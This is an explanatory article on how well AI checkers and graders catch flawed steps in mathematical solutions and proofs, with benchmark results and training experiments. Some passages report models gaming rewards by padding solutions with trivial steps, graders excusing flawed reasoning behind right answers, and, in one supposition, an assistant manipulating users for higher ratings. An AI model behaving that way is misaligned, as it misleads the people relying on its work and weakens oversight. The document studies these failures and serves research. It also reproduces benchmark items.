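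Comparing batches is even riskier. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. This assumes that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the referees passed only six of its submissions. The seventh is presumably the problem it lost to server errors. The models, problems, maximum proof length and grading scale also changed between the two batches, so a gain of two problems could reflect better systems, easier problems or chance. The fourth batch, planned for January 2027, will change the design again by testing open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download, separately from the rest.

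## Tests of automated step checkers

Expert refereeing like First Proof's is too slow to check the solutions that models write in training or everyday use, so developers rely on process reward models (PRMs) and LLM judges. Researchers measure how many flaws these checkers miss by running them on solutions with errors that experts have marked or the researchers have planted.

### Finding the first wrong step

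*ProcessBench*, whose 3,400 expert-marked solutions gave the process-error rates reported earlier, is mainly a test for checkers. The checker reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, then names the earliest step with an error or reports that there is none. One problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) instead of −cos(180° − θ), which leads to an answer of 28 instead of 152. A checker gets credit only if it names the third step, not if it just reports that the solution is wrong.

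Zheng and colleagues calculate a checker's accuracy separately on flawed solutions (*a*) and sound ones (*b*). The overall score, which they call F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A checker that approves everything has accuracies of 0% and 100%. The ordinary average is 50%, but the F1 is zero. With accuracies of 50% and 90%, the ordinary average is 70% and the F1 is 64%. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall, so the scores aren't comparable.)

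In the first tests in late 2024, existing PRMs did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and general models prompted to criticise each step did better. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the state of the art in October 2025 was an F1 of 78.3, achieved by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. That score predates the strongest current models, which may do better.

A high F1 score on *ProcessBench* is limited evidence that a checker can find flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in the set, 1,700 also end in a wrong answer. A checker that can solve the problem itself can tell from the final answer alone that these contain an error. In the other 521 (23%), the final answer is right, so the checker has to detect the error from the steps.

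Another test, PRMBench, requires the checker to judge every step instead of only finding the first wrong one. According to Pandit and colleagues, a language model created the flawed solutions by inserting errors into fully correct ones. This gives every step a label without experts having to search for mistakes, although people checked the results. But inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, and the problems are fairly easy.

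*Hard2Verify* uses natural errors on much harder problems. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent problems from ten Olympiad-level competitions, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if the step itself is valid. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

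The table shows F1 scores for some of the 29 checkers on two tasks: judging whether a whole solution is sound and finding its first wrong step.

| Checker | Whole solution | First wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

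The PRM that scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* scores less than half that here on the same task. Weak checkers fail mainly by approving almost everything. Llama's ordinary average of 49.4% and F1 of 2.5 on the second task together imply that it approves about 98% of sound solutions but finds the first error in only about 1% of flawed ones. GPT-5 does much better, but its two scores show that it often recognises a flawed solution without correctly locating the first error.

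### Planted flaws behind right answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested checkers on flawed solutions with correct final answers, so the checkers could not rely on a wrong answer as a sign of error. They created 1,001 such solutions by altering sound solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and *ProcessBench*. They call this collection VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". Each solution has one of four flaws.

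| Flaw | Solutions | How the team created it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing premise | 258 | Deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the question doesn't give |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | Put the steps in a random order |
| Missing step | 228 | Deleted an essential step |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | Had a language model write a solution that assumes or merely asserts its answer |

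In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The version with a missing step calculates 60 − 20 = 40, then skips subtracting the 15 and states that he rode 25 miles between the stops. A circular solution to another problem states that the number of trucks in a toy collection is "axiomatically mandated to be 20".

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct with no flaws in the reasoning. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as accurate if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got anything lower. Two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with the original sound solutions and the other with flawed solutions that had wrong answers, showed whether a model simply tended to grade high or low.

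| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading sound solutions | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed solutions with right answers | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The nine models did well on everything except flawed solutions with correct answers. OpenAI's o1 scored lowest on these (25.2%), followed by GPT-5 (51.6%) and DeepSeek R1 (53.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.4%. The other models were GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models caught most circular arguments, but all nine did poorly on missing steps.

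A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written the wrong-answer control solutions, so the graders might have been reacting to its style. To check this, the team had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. Five models still caught 89% to 99.6% of them.

The team recruited the 195 people online, all American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all from different problems, using the same scale and examples as the models. They earned $10, plus a small bonus for each correct response. People spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem, whereas the models wrote more text to grade flawed solutions with right answers than to solve problems.

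People were only 6.3 percentage points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems, whereas o1 and GPT-5 were more than 40 points worse. However, the comparison favours people in one respect, because their problems were all at grade-school level, while the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems and did worse on those.

People were also harsher, failing 17% of the sound solutions. One way to allow for this is to add a grader's accuracy on sound solutions to its accuracy on flawed ones and subtract 100. This score is the denominator in the earlier correction for checker error. For flawed solutions with right answers, it is at least 74 for Claude Fable 5, the best recent model, about 58 for people and at most 48 for GPT-5, so by this measure Claude Fable 5 is better than these people at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, and GPT-5 is worse.

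Developers train PRMs to judge steps, but the best of the three that the team tried, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 93.8% of those with wrong answers. It caught 91% of circular arguments and 49% of missing steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model gives too little weight to context, so a step can get a high score even if nothing before it supports it. They also suspect that PRMs learn to overlook such gaps when their training labels are based on whether a step leads to the right answer.

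### How the answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues argue that a right answer biases the models grading a solution. They first looked at the graders' reasoning text, or a summary if the developer published only that. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted these texts by how the grader approached the task. The graders often solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer and then missed the flaw. In other cases they noticed something odd but found an excuse for it. DeepSeek R1 noticed that Henry's solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but decided that the student had subtracted them "internally". GPT-6 Astra credited a circular solution with an equation that the solution didn't contain.

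Such excuses largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong. But this evidence is weak by itself, because a model's text may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The sorting was also unreliable: on a sample of 100 texts, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with human labels 73% of the time on the grader's approach and 75% on how the grader treated the flaw.

The team then examined the internal values of four open models using a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on those values. In gpt-oss-20B, the probe distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones with 89% accuracy when the model had graded them correctly. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had graded as sound. As the model wrote its assessment of these solutions, the probe's estimate of the chance that the reasoning was valid rose from about 50% to over 80%.

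Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the right answer gradually overrides the model's internal representation of the flaw. More simply, the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the true label. It was trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly, so the two always matched in its training data. A probe that predicted the verdict would be wrong whenever the model was.

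The last experiment tests causation by swapping the model's internal representation of the answer. The team took solutions that had fooled a model and added one to the final answer, for example changing 9 to 10. They ran the model on the altered text and saved its internal values at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original text, substituting the saved values at that position. The input still contained the right answer, but the model processed that part of the text as if the answer were wrong.

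After this swap, the models changed their verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases. Typing the wrong answer into the solution had a similar effect (51% to 87%). Swapping the values in only the layer where the probe worked best changed 14% to 47% of verdicts.

This is good evidence that the answer affects the verdict. It doesn't show that a right answer makes models miss flaws they would otherwise detect, because a wrong answer is a new error and a legitimate reason to reject the solution. In one published example, the altered solution gave 22*a*⁵ where the right term was 21*a*⁵. The model rejected it because of that coefficient and did not flag the circular argument. Hiding the answer and asking only about the steps would be a cleaner test, since it wouldn't introduce another error.

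Sun and colleagues also did not test their explanation for the bias, which is that developers train these models mainly to reach right answers. They acknowledge that they did not compare training methods.

### Whether shuffled and missing steps are errors

A more basic objection is that some planted flaws may not be errors. Every statement in a shuffled solution is still true, and a reader can put the steps back in order. Most readers can also subtract 15 from 40 without being shown the step. The *ProcessBench* annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity, and many teachers would give Henry's solution full marks. People in the VAIR study graded solutions with missing steps little better than chance, so the intended verdict wasn't obvious to them.

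Of the 1,001 solutions, 487 have shuffled or missing steps. A model that accepted all of these but caught every circular argument and missing premise would score 51.3%, almost exactly GPT-5's overall score. A score near 50% could therefore reflect a lenient standard more than an inability to spot bad logic. Such leniency can't explain o1's 25.2%, because o1 caught only about 252 flawed solutions in total and so must have missed at least half of the 514 with circular reasoning or a missing premise.

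The objection is weaker for shuffled steps than for missing ones because the instructions showed how to grade shuffling. One of the six grading examples was a shuffled solution that earned 1 out of 3 for its "illogical order". The instructions also mentioned "logical leaps" but gave no example of missing steps. A model that gives a shuffled solution full marks has therefore not followed the instructions, even if the standard it applied is reasonable. GPT-5.4 described one solution's order as "not ideal" but reported no real logical flaw.

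Another result suggests that models detect steps that are out of order but do not penalise them. The open model gpt-oss-20B correctly rejected only 22.8% of shuffled solutions, but a probe of its internal values identified 84.0% of them. The probe was trained on all types of case, including those that had fooled the model. For missing premises, the probe and the model's own verdicts were about equally accurate (66.4% and 68.2%).

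The checkers failed most clearly on questions with missing premises. If a question omits a number and the solution uses it anyway, the solver has made it up, and the instructions called for a grade of 0. The three larger open models accepted between 27% and 37% of such solutions. These results show better than the overall score whether a checker can detect unsupported reasoning.

### Graders of full proofs

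Problems that ask for a proof have no final answer that could help or mislead a grader. Four recent studies compare AI graders with experts on such problems. The oldest, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs by three models from 2025. Five people with national Olympiad or Putnam-level experience marked the proofs from 0 to 7. Given only the problem and the proof, o3 gave marks that differed from theirs by 1.7 points on average. DeepSeek-R1's marks differed by 2.8 points on average and were nearly always too generous, exceeding the experts' by an average of 2.6 points.

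*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 expert graders on more than 1,300 university mathematics proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs they failed, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge, passed 38.0%. The judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, and several were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without a derivation.

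A pass rate close to the experts' is poor evidence that a judge grades well. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, which was closer to the experts' rate than any other judge's. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed, and failed 12.3% of those that they passed. Per 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. These errors partly cancelled out, so its pass rate was only about 5 points too high.

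*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction could fix, so that a proof would not be rejected for a slip in notation. The proofs are harder to judge than average because the team preferred ones on which another model had given inconsistent verdicts.

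| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 |

Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 judges 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs. It accepts about 96 of the valid ones and, since it rejects only 37.9% of the invalid ones, about 62 of those. The share of invalid proofs falls only from 50% in the original batch to 39% among the roughly 158 accepted. GPT-5.5 would lower it to 25%, but would also reject 21 valid proofs.

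These shares depend heavily on the proportion of valid proofs in the original set, which F1 does not account for. If only 10% of proofs were valid, as might happen on hard research problems, 85% of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be invalid, as would 75% of those GPT-5.5 accepted. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of how many proofs are valid before deciding whether a judge is good enough.

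Judges also reject some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues required the judge's explanation to match the experts' analysis, the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 properly rejected fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. When it rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or harmless choice of notation as a serious error. The models that wrote the best proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, but they weren't reliably better judges overall, partly because of this strictness.

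*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) also uses planted errors. The team produced 48 solutions by introducing flaws into solutions of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each flaw to lower the mark by a specific amount. The study measures agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This measure penalises large differences in marks more than small ones.

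Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best score was 0.53. The test used only 48 solutions from six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.53 and 0.76 is large.

### Reference solutions and rubrics

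A *rubric*, or marking scheme, lists what a proof must establish and how many marks each part is worth. Ma and colleagues measured how much a rubric helps compared with a reference solution. The figures below are average differences from the experts' marks, so lower is better.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Rubric | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
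| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

A rubric helped every judge much more than a reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the rubric improved o3's marking but made the other judges' marking slightly worse. Part of the rubric's benefit may come from shared conventions, since the experts used the same rubrics to mark the proofs. If a rubric awards two marks for a lemma, a judge given that rubric will agree with the experts more often, even if it understands the proof no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

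The gains were smaller in the study by Ospanov and colleagues, where a reference and rubric together raised kappa by 0.06 on average. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution. In *QEDBench*, replacing a general rubric with one that also penalised advanced theorems used without proof barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts (0.69 and 0.67). Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions would bring little further improvement. But their experts had marked with the general rubric, so there was no reason to expect a judge that followed the stricter one to agree with them more. The result is better evidence that the judge largely ignored the extra rules.

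Both aids also require an existing solution, so they can reduce the work of grading in competitions, courses and model training but aren't available for open problems.

### Repeated verdicts and trained judges

Asking a judge several times is easier, but the gains are modest. Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader, which combines a strong model, both aids and repeated marking, had an average error of 0.93 marks, compared with 0.96 for the best single attempt in the table above. Ospanov and colleagues found that when the judge had both aids, taking the most common of 16 marks raised kappa by about 5% compared with a single attempt.

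A grader that makes fairly small marking errors can still be accurate enough to choose between proofs. When ProofGrader picked the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 marks out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail judge and 4.62 for experts.

Ospanov and colleagues changed the task that the model repeats. Their system, MABGrader, has a model write an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, rates how fair each argument is, and makes further attempts at the most promising marks. Compared with the best results from simple voting, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and a rubric.

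A stricter rule is to accept a proof only if a judge accepts it on every attempt. Kong and colleagues applied this rule to a 35-billion-parameter judge trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs. They tested the judge on 94 proofs kept out of its training.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
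| After training | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| After training, eight unanimous verdicts | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Training the judge helped far more than repeating its verdicts. If the eight verdicts had been independent, only 19% of valid proofs and fewer than one in 100,000 invalid ones (0.23^8) would have passed all eight. In fact, 79% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones did, so the judge mostly repeated its first verdict, including its mistakes. The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.5 may be smaller on new material, because the team had trained it on other proofs of problems from the same benchmark.

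### Sending selected cases to experts

An automated judge that is not reliable enough to use alone can still reduce the number of proofs that experts have to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that F1 is the wrong target for this purpose, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and discarding one can be a serious loss. It instead proposes *one-sided verification*, which aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%. Experts then read everything that passes.

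Let *p* be the share of all solutions that are valid, *r* the share of invalid solutions that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of expert reviews for each valid solution found is then

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

If 10% of solutions are valid, experts without a checker read an average of ten solutions to find a valid one. On research problems from First Proof, a vote among 16 verdicts by gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9% of invalid solutions while losing at most 5% of valid ones. With a 5% loss, filtering solutions by this vote would lower the average to 7.1.

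Nie and colleagues improved on this by separating the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter. Their system, OSVerify, splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and asks a model to propose errors in each, while still showing it the whole solution. A second stage judges each proposed error 16 times, rating it as substantial, minor or not real. The system rejects the solution if enough of the ratings for any one error are "substantial". The idea is that checking a specific proposed error is easier than searching a long argument for errors.

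On the First Proof problems, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of invalid solutions under the same 5% limit, which would lower the number of reviews in the example to 5.0. After further training of the second stage, it rejected 62.3%, which would lower the number to 4.6. Adding more votes to the simple voting method didn't make it match OSVerify, because its performance levelled off. On average across three benchmarks, experts had to read 46% fewer invalid solutions with OSVerify than with voting, and 57% fewer when OSVerify had the further training.

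The average probably overstates the benefit. The largest cut, 83% with the trained version, came from Putnam problems, where the valid solutions were official ones and the invalid ones came from AI models, so a checker could partly tell them apart by style. The cut on the First Proof problems was 41%. For every method, the team also chose the rejection threshold that worked best on the test solutions. A user would have to set it in advance, using other solutions known to be valid, and might reject more than 5% of the valid ones.

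Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions held after revision, so checking only the conclusions would have missed the invalid steps.

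## Training experiments that reward steps or answers

A checker's mistake can do more harm in training than in an expert's review, where it may affect only one proof. If the checker passes a flawed proof during training, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to write others like it. A training experiment therefore has to show that the model's steps improved, not just that it reached more right answers or learned to write what the grader accepts.

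### From step labels to a reward

Process supervision starts with splitting solutions into steps. Lightman and colleagues made this easy by first training their model to put each step on its own line. People or programs then label the steps, often stopping at the first error. The developer trains a process reward model (PRM) on these labels to predict the probability that each step is correct.

To compare whole solutions, the developer has to turn the step scores into one number. Two common rules are to multiply the scores or to take the lowest. The rules can disagree, as with these two four-step solutions:

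| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The product of the step scores ranks A, which has one doubtful step, above B, which is mildly doubtful throughout. The minimum reverses that order. The product also gives longer solutions lower scores, because each extra step scored below 1 reduces it. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where the product led to right answers on 78.2% of problems and the minimum on 77.6%.

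The developer can use this score to choose among a model's solutions or to reward the model in training. Choosing doesn't change the model, so only training can teach it to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Two early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned almost entirely from answers. Starting from five worked examples, it generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer, for up to five rounds. Another version learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. The team counted this as process supervision because the model learned from every step.

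The team also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learned to predict whether a solution would reach the correct answer, and a process-supervised reward model (PRM) learned from human labels for the steps of 1,560 solutions. Each system wrote 96 solutions per test problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. To measure process errors, people marked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers from each system.

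| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Process-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
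| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The first two systems got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but the one trained on answers had a much higher process-error rate. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The answer-trained system correctly calculated that he uses 12 masks every two days, but it wrote in its explanation that "there are 2 days in a day".

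The ranges in brackets show how much the raters disagreed. The lower figure includes only errors that both raters marked, and the upper figure includes errors that either rater marked. The ranges for the first two systems overlap, and the differences among the systems below 6% are too small to interpret.

The ORM judged steps surprisingly well. Even without training on step labels, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% agreement with the answer-based labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. This would explain why reinforcement learning on the ORM's scores gave a process-error rate of only 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be weaker outside mathematics, because in other fields bad behaviour can earn high ratings. For example, an assistant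 that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction scores.

This experiment measured whether the steps were valid, and the low error rates can't come from fooling the PRM, because people judged the final solutions. But reinforcement learning on PRM scores did not measurably improve the steps compared with using the PRM to choose among solutions. The error rates were 3.8% with reinforcement learning and 3.5% with choosing.

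Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, GPT-4, and the harder problems in MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution. To get the most from the labelling, the team mainly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong answer. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions were correct, so PRM800K probably contains few flawed solutions with right answers.

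The 78.2% mentioned above is the share of 500 test problems on which the PRM picked a solution with the right answer from 1,860 candidates per problem. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting, however many candidates there were. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's larger lead, compared with the earlier near-tie on final answers, to their much larger set of step labels.

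All these scores count right final answers. The team did not measure how many of the chosen solutions had valid steps. It also deliberately did not use the PRM to train the solution-writing model, so the experiment can't show whether a model rewarded by this PRM would reason better or exploit its mistakes. The PRM did make mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM approved a solution that counted five ways for them to swap balls of the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from.

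Lightman and colleagues examined flawed solutions with right answers more directly in a smaller experiment, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: the large PRM's rating of each step, its rating of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step ratings worked best, but whole-solution ratings also beat answer checking. They explain that answer checking labels flawed solutions with right answers as good examples. Part of the benefit of process supervision may therefore come from removing these bad examples, rather than from showing where each error is. The experiment again measured performance only by the number of right answers.

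### Step labels estimated from answers

Many developers avoid the cost of human labels by using *Monte Carlo* estimation, the automatic method mentioned earlier. It scores a step by how often a model, called the completer, reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule that counts a step as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

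This rule tests whether the solution can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. Suppose the completer corrects a certain error 20% of the time. At least one of eight completions will then succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8), so the wrong step will usually get a positive label. On hard problems, valid steps sometimes get negative labels. If completions from a valid step succeed only 10% of the time, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

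Ding and colleagues compared the human labels in *ProcessBench* with labels estimated from four open models' completions. The models tended to place the first error too early on questions they could rarely solve from scratch. The stronger Qwen models tended to place it too late on questions they usually solved, because they could recover from mistakes. Using a stronger model for the completions therefore doesn't eliminate the labeling errors.

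Their method, SCAN, reduces it in three ways:

- It estimates step labels only for questions that the completer usually answers correctly.
- It divides a step's score by the completer's success rate on the whole question, up to a maximum of 1. If two of eight completions succeed on a question that the completer solves half the time, the adjusted score is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.
- It uses these adjusted scores, instead of a firm "correct", for the two steps before the apparent first error, because the real error often comes slightly earlier.

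With these changes, a PRM's F1 score on *ProcessBench* rose from 19.9 to 59.1, although the labels came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Adding labels from two other small models made the PRM do better than one trained on PRM800K.

SCAN does little about flawed solutions with right answers, though. Running eight completions from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions, so Ding and colleagues saved compute by estimating step labels only for solutions with wrong answers. If a solution reached the right answer to a question the completer usually solved, they treated every step as valid. They found relatively few errors in these solutions, which makes the shortcut reasonable, but a PRM trained this way learns to score any flawed steps that remain as valid.

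### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of rewarding a model only for right answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, this way and collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students then checked the solutions and sorted the flaws into six classes.

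| Class | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, when *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Using an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring that a rule holds for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right result after confused or invalid steps, without deriving it | 21 |
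| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when that happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Mang and colleagues also use 16/64 as an example of numerical coincidence. A less familiar example is a process that reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model treated each of the three moves as a complete round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because every two rounds return the point to where it was.

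The classes vary in seriousness. Many teachers would forgive an unchecked division by *x*, but a miracle step means that part of the argument is missing. In one example, a solution sets up a wrong equation, finds *x* = −827, and then gives the correct value, 73, on the next line.

To find out where such answers come from, the team made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This suggests that the model could often produce the answer before it had worked out an argument, perhaps because the problem was in its original training data. But the comparison involves few miracle steps, and Mang and colleagues say the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

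As a remedy, the team replaced the answer-based reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six classes of flaw, and used the rubrics to mark sample solutions. The team trained another 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these marks, then used it to reward the model that solved problems. Among solutions this grader gave 0 out of 10, 98.2% were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks.

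Mang and colleagues report that, with 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained on rubrics produced at least one right answer with approved reasoning on 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on answers. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

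These figures may partly reflect the model learning to write solutions that Gemini scores highly, because Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training examples and judged the results. The counts of flaws also leave out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, because the team wanted to study errors that the reward could address. If training made flawed solutions more likely to get full marks, the counts would fall even though the flaws remained.

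The AIME figures are also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a problem counts as solved if even one of its 1,024 solutions is wrongly approved. Gemini approved only 9 (3%) of the 304 right-answer solutions that the annotators had found flawed. But if a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 100 times, and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 95% chance that the judge will approve at least one of those solutions.

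The human labels that Mang and colleagues collected to test Gemini show a smaller improvement. The annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers (38%) from the model trained on answers and 153 of 457 (33%) from the model trained on rubrics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, so the rubrics probably did help the model solve more problems properly, but they did much less to make a right answer a reliable sign of good reasoning.

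Stronger models make these errors too. The team chose 32 problems on which its answer-trained model had reached the right answer only by flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, because these were chosen for having a flawed route to the answer.

### Blending and filtering

Adding a PRM's score to the reward for a right answer can lead a model to pad its solutions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged the PRM's scores over the steps of each solution and combined the result with the answer reward. The model learned to add repetitive steps that raised the average, and its responses grew uncontrollably longer.

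Solution A in the earlier example shows why this works. Adding ten trivial steps scored 0.99 would raise its average score from 0.85 to 0.95 without fixing the doubtful step. The minimum would stay at 0.60, and the product would fall from 0.49 to 0.44. Scoring by the minimum or the product therefore removes the incentive to pad, but a model could still learn to exploit errors in the PRM's scores for individual steps.

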